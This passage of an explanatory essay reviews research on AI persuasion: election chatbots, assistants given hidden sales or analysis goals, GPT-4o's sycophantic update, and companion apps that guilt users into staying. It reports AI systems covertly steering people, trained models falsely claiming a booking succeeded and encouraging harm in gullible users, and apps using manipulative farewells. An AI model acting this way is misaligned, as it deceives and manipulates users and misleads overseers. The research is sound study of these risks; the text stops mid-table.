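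Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The *Science* study used an automated check, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate under the factual prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Adding the reward model to the open models made them slightly less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

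The evidence suggests that lying was not what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pressed for ever more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material. A designer who asks only for persuasion could therefore get false claims as well.

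In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. True and false claims were associated with about equal persuasion. If this holds generally, a designer who cares only about persuading people has little reason to make the system accurate.

The number of factual claims also makes these conversations hard to classify. Rational persuasion relies on facts, but few people could check 37 claims in about 14 minutes, which is more than two a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, instant messages gave people less chance to think of objections. But they also note that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade quickly, and that the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. This is some evidence that people were thinking about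 what they read.

### Voters in three countries

During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates (*Nature*, 2025). Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that these conversations changed people's preferences among candidates more than traditional video advertisements do.

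Scientific American reports that the results were more striking among the roughly 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles than among Americans choosing between presidential candidates. The largest change came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade, and the AI was less persuasive when it didn't use evidence. Many participants were still influenced a month later.

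The models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to David Rand, one of the researchers. The experimenters chose the candidates and had a model argue for each side, so the imbalance came from the models or the material they drew on. A campaign could spread more falsehoods than its rival even if both used the same software and instructions.

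This study is closer to politics than one about policy statements because its participants had a vote coming up. But they were still in an experiment, and they reported a preference rather than casting a ballot.

### How much of the effect lasted

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

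About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 to keep or share, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on the new decision. This need not worry a fundraiser, who already has the money, but anyone who wants to hold a population's loyalty for years would need more than one conversation.

### Why the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

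Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that models can persuade people but doubts that this will matter as much as many expect. He thinks being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

The arithmetic of attention is unforgiving. The average effect on everyone a campaign targets is

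share who hold the conversation × effect on those people

If a campaign offered an AI conversation to 100,000 voters and 3% of them accepted and stayed for 15 minutes, an effect of 12.9 points on those voters would average about 0.4 points across the whole list. If the effect faded as it did in the follow-up, less than 0.1 points would remain by the next year. The experiments avoided the problem of low uptake by paying people to take part.

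Self-selection adds to the difficulty. In the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed were the easiest to persuade. Campaigns most want to reach these people, but they are probably the least likely to open a chat with the other side's bot. The bot's users may mostly be supporters, who have less room to change. Online survey participants also differ from people who would never sign up for a study. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but every subgroup consisted of volunteers.

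Participants in these experiments heard one side of an issue and rated it straight afterwards, whereas voters hear from the opposing party, the news and their families in the weeks before an election. If both parties use equally good models, much of the effect may cancel out. The persuaders in the experiments were also all strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message from a friend can be unusually effective.

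The weakest part of the sceptics' case so far is the idea that people might also learn to distrust AI and dismiss whatever it tells them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or not labelled at all. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the messages changed opinions by similar amounts in all three groups. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them did not make it detectably less persuasive.

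Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking to either a chatbot or another person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assumed that an AI's position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion, so they saw little point in trying to convince it. A law requiring chatbots to identify themselves may still be worthwhile, but these results give no reason to expect it to protect people from persuasion.

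Even so, these experiments can't rule out that distrust limits persuasion, because everyone in them had already agreed to read or talk. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts a campaign's chatbot may delete its message without reading it.

The attention argument applies much less to the owner of a popular assistant, who already has an audience, whether the goal is to sell products or win votes. The owner could also have the assistant return to a subject whenever a user did, though nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

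Competing messages cancel out only if the competitors are evenly matched. A party without access to the best models could hire skilled people instead, but the results against debaters and canvassers suggest that these people would be less persuasive in text. The side with AI may also have a cost advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest, even though AI makes arguments almost free to produce, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. This supports Simon's point about attention.

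### What field evidence would settle it

By 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with the public. No large effects have been visible so far, but this is weak evidence either way, because an effect of half a percentage point would not show up in an election result that depends on many other things.

A campaign that already texts voters could run a much better test. It would randomly choose which voters its chatbot contacts, then compare everyone chosen with everyone else. The comparison would have to include chosen voters who never reply, because counting only those who talked would reintroduce self-selection. Since ballots are secret, researchers would have to randomise whole voting districts and compare official results, or survey people and trust their answers. A third group, contacted by human canvassers, would show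 whether AI adds anything to what campaigns do now.

The sceptics should expect the difference across the full list to be close to zero, and no larger when the opposing campaign is active too. Contacting some voters once and others every week would test whether persuasion accumulates. A clear effect on votes several months after the first contact would be strong evidence against the sceptics, while a precise result near zero would mean that the laboratory figures are a poor guide to campaigns of this kind. The experiment would not settle how persuasive popular assistants are, because their users start the conversation themselves. To test those, a company would have to vary what its assistant argues for among users who have agreed to take part, and let outsiders publish the results.

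## Assistants given a hidden goal

People who ask an assistant to recommend a book or help with an analysis usually assume that it is working for them. In three experiments from 2026, researchers gave assistants an additional aim without telling the people using them. The aim was to sell certain books, argue for one side of a question, or promote one way of analysing data. Unlike the political chatbots, which offered people little besides an argument, these assistants seemed to be helping with the user's task, which may have made their advice look more neutral.

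### Advertising in chatbots

Selling is the hidden goal with the most obvious financial motive. Language models are expensive to train and run, and their use has grown faster than their revenue. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) argues that this makes advertising attractive to the companies that run them. Google has had ads in its AI search summaries since 2024. OpenAI announced tests of ads in ChatGPT in 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a "last resort". Amazon and Walmart have built their own shopping assistants.

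Salvi and colleagues cite industry figures showing that 30% to 45% of US consumers already use generative AI to research or compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with AI's help in December 2025. Forecasters expect shopping through AI agents to bring in up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030.

An ad can appear beside a chatbot's answer or inside it. People can scroll past an ad in a separate box, as they can with a search engine, though many struggle to recognise even search ads. If the company has told the model to favour an advertiser, the advertising is in the answer itself, because the same model chooses which products to mention and how to describe them. A company's promise to label its ads therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its answers are neutral. Outsiders can hardly check whether a model favours advertisers without seeing its instructions and logs.

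### A bookshop with a bias

Salvi and colleagues measured how much difference it makes when an assistant promotes products in its answers. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. No publisher had paid for a place, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

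Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Others used a neutral chatbot, which also showed sponsored books first but described every book in the catalogue's own words. A persuasive chatbot looked identical, but the researchers had instructed it to talk people into choosing the sponsored books. In one variation on the persuasive chatbot, they labelled those books "Sponsored" and warned participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products. In the other, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

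| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot told to be subtle | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

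A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the persuasive chatbot's rate was nearly three times the search engine's. The neutral chatbot is a better comparison, because it differed from the persuasive one only in its instructions. Those instructions added 34 points. Replacing the search engine with the neutral chatbot added about four points, which could be due to chance.

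The researchers ran the chatbots on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. The results did not differ significantly between models, so any safeguards the developers had built in did not prevent covert selling.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. The subtle chatbot beat the neutral one by about 14 points, less than half the gain from unrestrained persuasion. Hiding it also made little difference to how many people noticed, with 22.3% of participants reporting any bias in the persuasive chatbot and 14.6% in the subtle one. A company that cared only about immediate sales might decide not to hide the persuasion.

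The people who became suspicious were usually right. With the persuasive chatbot, about 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored. Low detection scores therefore came mostly from people who never suspected anything.

### How the chatbots sold books

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a fantasy novel and one of the five results is sponsored. The chatbot might promote that novel without saying anything false, by writing a warm paragraph linking it to the books she said she loved, then describing the next one in half a sentence and mentioning that some readers find it slow.

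Salvi and colleagues found this pattern when they classified the descriptions. The persuasive chatbot connected sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books, and it wrote 67 more words about them. It attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often. Plainly false praise was rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

Making the alternatives less appealing seemed to matter most. Caveats about rival books had the strongest association with a sale, followed by unenthusiastic descriptions of them. Praise for the sponsored book had no clear association, but the models praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were few unpraised ones for comparison. The models also adapted their tactics to each conversation, so these associations may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

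The chatbot also described sponsored books in less analytical language than other books, whereas the most successful political chatbots relied on facts. People choosing a novel may care less about evidence than people judging a policy. Checking for false statements would catch very little of this kind of selling, since much of the influence came from how enthusiastically the chatbot described each book.

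When the researchers told the models to be subtle, the models mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. The gap on this measure fell from 42 points to 8. They still attached caveats to the other books 38 points more often, perhaps because a caveat can pass for honest advice.

### What people did once they knew

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to a chatbot would have been more likely to take the money.

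That reading is too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet roughly two-thirds of participants gave theirs up for a dollar, so most of them can't have wanted it much. All the books on offer also came from a search matching what the person had asked for, so a reader whom the chatbot steered from one suitable thriller to another lost little and had no particular reason to value the sponsored one less. The result does suggest that people were about as content with their choices as those who used the neutral chatbot.

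The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, pointed out the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasive versions, the share of people keeping a sponsored book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who first kept it. Search users barely changed their minds. People may resent being steered by something they have talked to more than they resent a doctored list, and this gives companies a reason to worry about their reputation. But participants reacted only after a researcher told them about the steering, and a company's customers may never find out.

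### Why labels made little difference

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that labels and a warning would protect people. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with them, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, so a small benefit remains possible. Of the people who received both the labels and the warning, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

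The 35.1% detection score in this version is based on whether people said they had noticed bias or promotional steering, not whether they had seen the labels. Someone who saw the word "Sponsored" but thought the advice was fair would say no and score zero, so the score doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people noticed the labels without letting them affect how they judged the advice.

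The debriefing gives some support to this. People who had seen the labels gave up their books about as often as people who had not, so the full explanation seems to have added something the labels left out. A "Sponsored" tag beside a search result explains why that result is at the top. In a chat, a reader also needs to discount the arguments for the sponsored book and the faint praise for its unlabeled rivals. The models sometimes made matters worse by presenting the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

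Labeling policy messages as AI-written also failed to reduce persuasion in the experiments on political opinion. It is more surprising that disclosing a commercial interest did so little, because people have long experience of salespeople.

Salvi and colleagues think labels are still necessary but that regulators should also consider requiring companies to separate recommendations from sales, letting independent auditors inspect system prompts, or restricting particular techniques. Separation would address the cause most directly, because a model that isn't told which products are sponsored can't favour them for being sponsored. It would be harder to apply to a shop's own assistant, which people expect to sell the shop's goods.

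Existing law may not cover such cases. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Nudging a reader toward a different novel hardly qualifies, even if a company does it to millions of people and earns a great deal from it. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies that offer AI companions to report on their advertising practices.

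### Counting manipulation and measuring its effect

The bookshop experiment measured how well covert selling worked, but not how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind's studies of Gemini 3 Pro measured both. Two system prompts gave the model a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues call the one that asked for manipulative tactics *explicit* and the one that forbade deception *non-explicit*.

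The researchers calculated propensity as

replies containing at least one manipulative tactic ÷ all replies

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging a group of people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They used a language model to count these tactics and tested its judgments against 5,401 annotations by crowd workers, as well as annotations by experts and their own team. They ran this test only on conversations about policy, so the rates of 30.3% and 8.8% cover only that subject.

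The lower rate, from the non-explicit condition, is arguably more worrying, because a company that gives a model a side to argue for can expect some manipulation even if it forbids lying. If manipulative tactics appeared independently in each reply, a person who received five replies in that condition would have a 37% chance of encountering at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that has appealed to fear once may well do so again in the same conversation.

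Efficacy depends on where each person started. People who began on the opposite side of the midpoint from the model's goal counted as successes if they crossed it, while those who were neutral or already leaned the model's way had to move further in that direction. Akbulut and colleagues also recorded whether people agreed to take a practical step, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and whether they committed money.

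They compared each result with that of the slanted information cards using an *odds ratio*. Suppose 50 of 100 people who talked to the model switched sides, and 25 of 100 who read the cards did. The odds of switching are 1 to 1 in the chat group and 1 to 3 among the card readers, so the odds ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing leaning | Switched sides | Agreed to a practical step | Committed money |
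|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Investments | Both beat the cards, explicit version by more | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference | Both versions beat the cards |
| Food supplements | Non-explicit version did worse than the cards | Explicit version beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |

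The model was most effective on investments, where people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people understand the technical details. If so, some of the measured effect may have come from good explanations, although the model gave them only to push people toward one fund.

Its weak results on supplements have at least two possible causes. The supplement cards included invented focus-group reviews and worked better than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements than on policy or investments, perhaps because its safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its prompt. A health company using a model with looser safeguards might get a different result.

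People in India differed from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but not always in the same direction. On policy and supplements, people in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. A developer that tests a model only on Americans could misjudge its effects elsewhere.

Propensity was a poor guide to efficacy, as the policy conversations showed, and individual tactics had mixed results. People changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Causation may also run the other way, since a model may appeal to someone's guilt because that person is resisting.

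A developer who trained a model to stop appealing to fear would therefore make it manipulate less often, but not necessarily make it less effective at changing decisions. That might still be worth doing, since many people object to manipulation even when it fails. But a designer who wants results seems to have little need for crude tactics that users might notice and complain about.

The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, so the studies can't separate the effect of that goal from the effect of having a conversation instead of reading cards. In the bookshop, the neutral chatbot made it possible to separate the two.

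### Experts whose agents took sides

Shoppers and survey participants might be easy to steer because they know little about the subject. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial with professional analysts, who had the training to form their own views. Fifty of them evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to decide whether the programme worked and what the cooperative should do with it.

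In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices, each with two reasonable options: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, how to compare farms, which farms to include, and how to weight the data. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The researchers had told the agent not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it, but the analysts did not know it had a position.

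The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind the announcement, expresses the same result as an effect of 72 points, which is the difference between choosing an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the alternative. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* puts agreement at 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the farms to include.

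An analyst with no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by accepting a suggestion, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. Analysts who had already taken a side are a better test of the agent's influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 60% of them changed their choice when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. A coin toss had decided which option the agent would argue for, so the same analyst would often have heard an equally confident case for keeping their original choice.

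The analysts heard honest reasons that they could inspect, and the agent did not use trickery or emotional pressure. But they did not hear the other side's case, and they had no hint that the agent would have argued it just as readily. Honest argument can steer people very effectively if the designer controls which arguments they hear.

### Reaching the conclusion through the method

The agent was less successful when it argued directly about the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme to all farms when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. In their main analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points and could not rule out chance (p = 0.069). By then, the analysts had numbers and a target for how much the programme had to raise productivity.

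But the agent had already influenced the numbers. In an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to either roll out or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A designer who wanted a particular conclusion might do better to steer the technical choices that lead to it, which attract less scrutiny, than to argue for the conclusion. For example, a supplier's agent could favour a flattering measure of productivity and leave the analyst to make the recommendation unprompted.

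The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately but gave the agent little credit. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced them about as much as those who acknowledged its leading role. A manager who asked these analysts to explain their work would have heard a competent explanation and had no reason to suspect the agent's part in it.

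Experts do not always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. This is compatible with the result for the analysts because the tasks differed. The radiologists could combine a prediction with their own information, while the analysts worked with an agent that supplied arguments for choices with no correct answer. Deference may depend less on expertise than on whether people can judge the advice independently.

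Working without an agent isn't clearly a solution. Of the 11 other analysts who chose to work alone, six made serious errors in their methods, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Those who worked alone also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. But they had less experience on average, so the groups are hard to compare.

The researchers propose, among other things, that the agent present the case for both options and that it ask experts for their opinion before giving its own. Asking experts first looks weak by itself, given how many analysts abandoned a choice they had already made, but it would at least leave a record of the change. Presenting both cases addresses the problem more directly, although a company with a hidden goal could still make one of them sound better, as the bookshop chatbots did.

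### Low stakes and no second opinion

The participants had little to lose. Someone who chose the wrong novel would waste a few evenings, and the farming cooperative did not exist. Akbulut and colleagues let people commit only small bonuses to invented charities, funds and supplements, because causing real harm would have been unethical. People choosing a mortgage would probably take longer and ask more questions.

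Money may not make people much more careful, though. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions with deliberately wrong hints from an AI. Participants could always say they didn't know, but the hints made them far less likely to. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. The sums in such experiments are much smaller than a mortgage, so this answers only part of the objection.

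The participants also had no second opinion. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to look the books up online and excluded anyone who used another AI tool. Akbulut and colleagues did not let people leave the browser window, partly to keep them from discovering that the charities were fictitious. At home, a shopper can read reviews or ask a rival company's assistant the same question, and any disagreement gives her a reason to be suspicious.

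An assistant may not protect its user enough if the other side has a better one. Anthropic tested this in a small market where Claude agents haggled over real items for people who each had a $100 budget. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker models got worse deals and did not notice. A free assistant might therefore offer limited protection against a large retailer's best model.

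Other features of the experiments probably made the effects smaller than a company could achieve. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would choose products that suited each customer. Their participants also used the chatbot only once. A company's assistant can learn from thousands of sales which approach works, and its regular users may trust it more after each good recommendation. Repeated use could also make them more wary, and none of the three experiments lasted long enough to show which happens.

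Finally, the researchers wrote the hidden goals themselves and, in Anthropic's case, deliberately made the agent's preferences strong enough to measure. The results show what a designer could get from a few lines of instructions, but not how many companies give such instructions or how strongly an assistant would favour one option without them. An assistant's uninstructed preferences matter even when companies are honest, because if many research teams rely on the same model and it happens to prefer one method, their studies may agree and look like independent confirmation.

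## Influence that no designer planned

Assistants can also change people's decisions when nobody has told them to argue for a side. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them. The chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

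### How approval turned into flattery

OpenAI's explanation starts with the stage of post-training in which the company scores a model's answers and trains the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

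In an invented example, a woman tells the chatbot that she wants to quit her job to sell candles. One reply warns her about the risks and another calls the plan brilliant. The main signal gives the warning 0.8 and the praise 0.5, while user approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the warning scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If approval makes up half, the praise scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Above 37.5%, the praise always scores higher, and training makes praise more likely in other conversations too. An engineer who raised the weight to catch more bad answers could cause this without meaning to encourage anyone to quit a job.

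The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but people who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

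OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the new version. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now often train models on examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave, but human feedback remains central. Most of that feedback records what people liked at the time, and few people come back to report how the advice worked out.

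### An incentive without a plan

OpenAI had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a mistake is less embarrassing than a plan to manipulate people. But the explanation also fits a more general argument that does not depend on the company's honesty.

If a chatbot's reward depends on a good rating or a longer conversation, it depends partly on the user's mood and beliefs, which the chatbot's replies can change. Training reinforces the kinds of reply that earn a high reward, whether by helping the user or by influencing their feelings. Carroll and colleagues made the same argument about video recommenders.

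Carroll and colleagues add that a system may never act on this incentive to influence people, for example because it had too little training to discover manipulative replies. The incentive also depends on the period over which the developer measures the reward. A model rewarded for each reply can get more reward by flattering people, while one rewarded for bringing them back over several months could also get more by making them dependent on it.

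In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the argument by training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and received an error message that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling, though the researchers had never told it to do either.

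In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use with a chatbot. The researchers made as few as 2% of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they revealed. It encouraged their harmful behaviour but gave everyone else sensible advice, so a developer who checked a sample of ordinary conversations could easily have missed the problem.

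Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model was small, its users were simulated, and larger models with better training may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that the incentive alone can produce harmful behaviour in a model that started with safety training and mostly behaved well.

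An AI system can also influence people in unplanned ways without being rewarded for it. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the company's LaMDA model for discriminatory language in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient. Google did not want to persuade him of this, and it put him on leave.

### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, studied whether real users reward harmful influence. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

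They describe three kinds of harm, using the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic needs first when that does not reflect her values. Or it might distort her action by writing a public comment for her that fails to express her position. Under these definitions, neither changing one's mind nor taking advice is a harm in itself.

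The researchers could not see what people valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot. For values, it is severe when a person systematically hands moral judgments to the assistant, and for actions, when she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life. Claude models did the rating to protect users' privacy. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the models could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

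About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each kind still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

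Some people showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had done something that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because people who regret a decision may never mention it to the chatbot.

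The false beliefs usually came from the user rather than from Claude. For example, a user who suspected that colleagues or the police were following him asked for confirmation, received it in emphatic terms and built a more elaborate theory on it. Claude didn't steer him toward the belief, but this kind of influence can still end a marriage or lose someone a job.

To study the trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The new models Anthropic had released shortly before that increase, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, may have caused the rise, but it took several months and other explanations are plausible. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users may also have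 complained about fewer plain errors as the models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. More people were discussing risky subjects too, but this can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also went up within those subjects.

Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. This is most likely because they had asked for validation or a decision and received it. Ratings were also above average when people had adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Developers can therefore learn about harm from a rating only if the user has noticed the harm. The evidence is indirect, though, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less obliging answer.

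A developer doesn't have to pass these preferences on to the model. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 prompts written to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and choosing the ones the preference model scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant took over. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset people's liking for validation. But using it did not reduce the behaviour either, so the problem would probably persist without further work.

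### Guilt at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Their influence is harder to excuse as an accident, because most of them earn more when people stay longer. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, described in Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025).

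De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked every reply for emotional manipulation.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, gave none. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the share was much larger than the team had expected.

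The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative message taken from the apps. People could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
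|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to hold the person back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to abandon it | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

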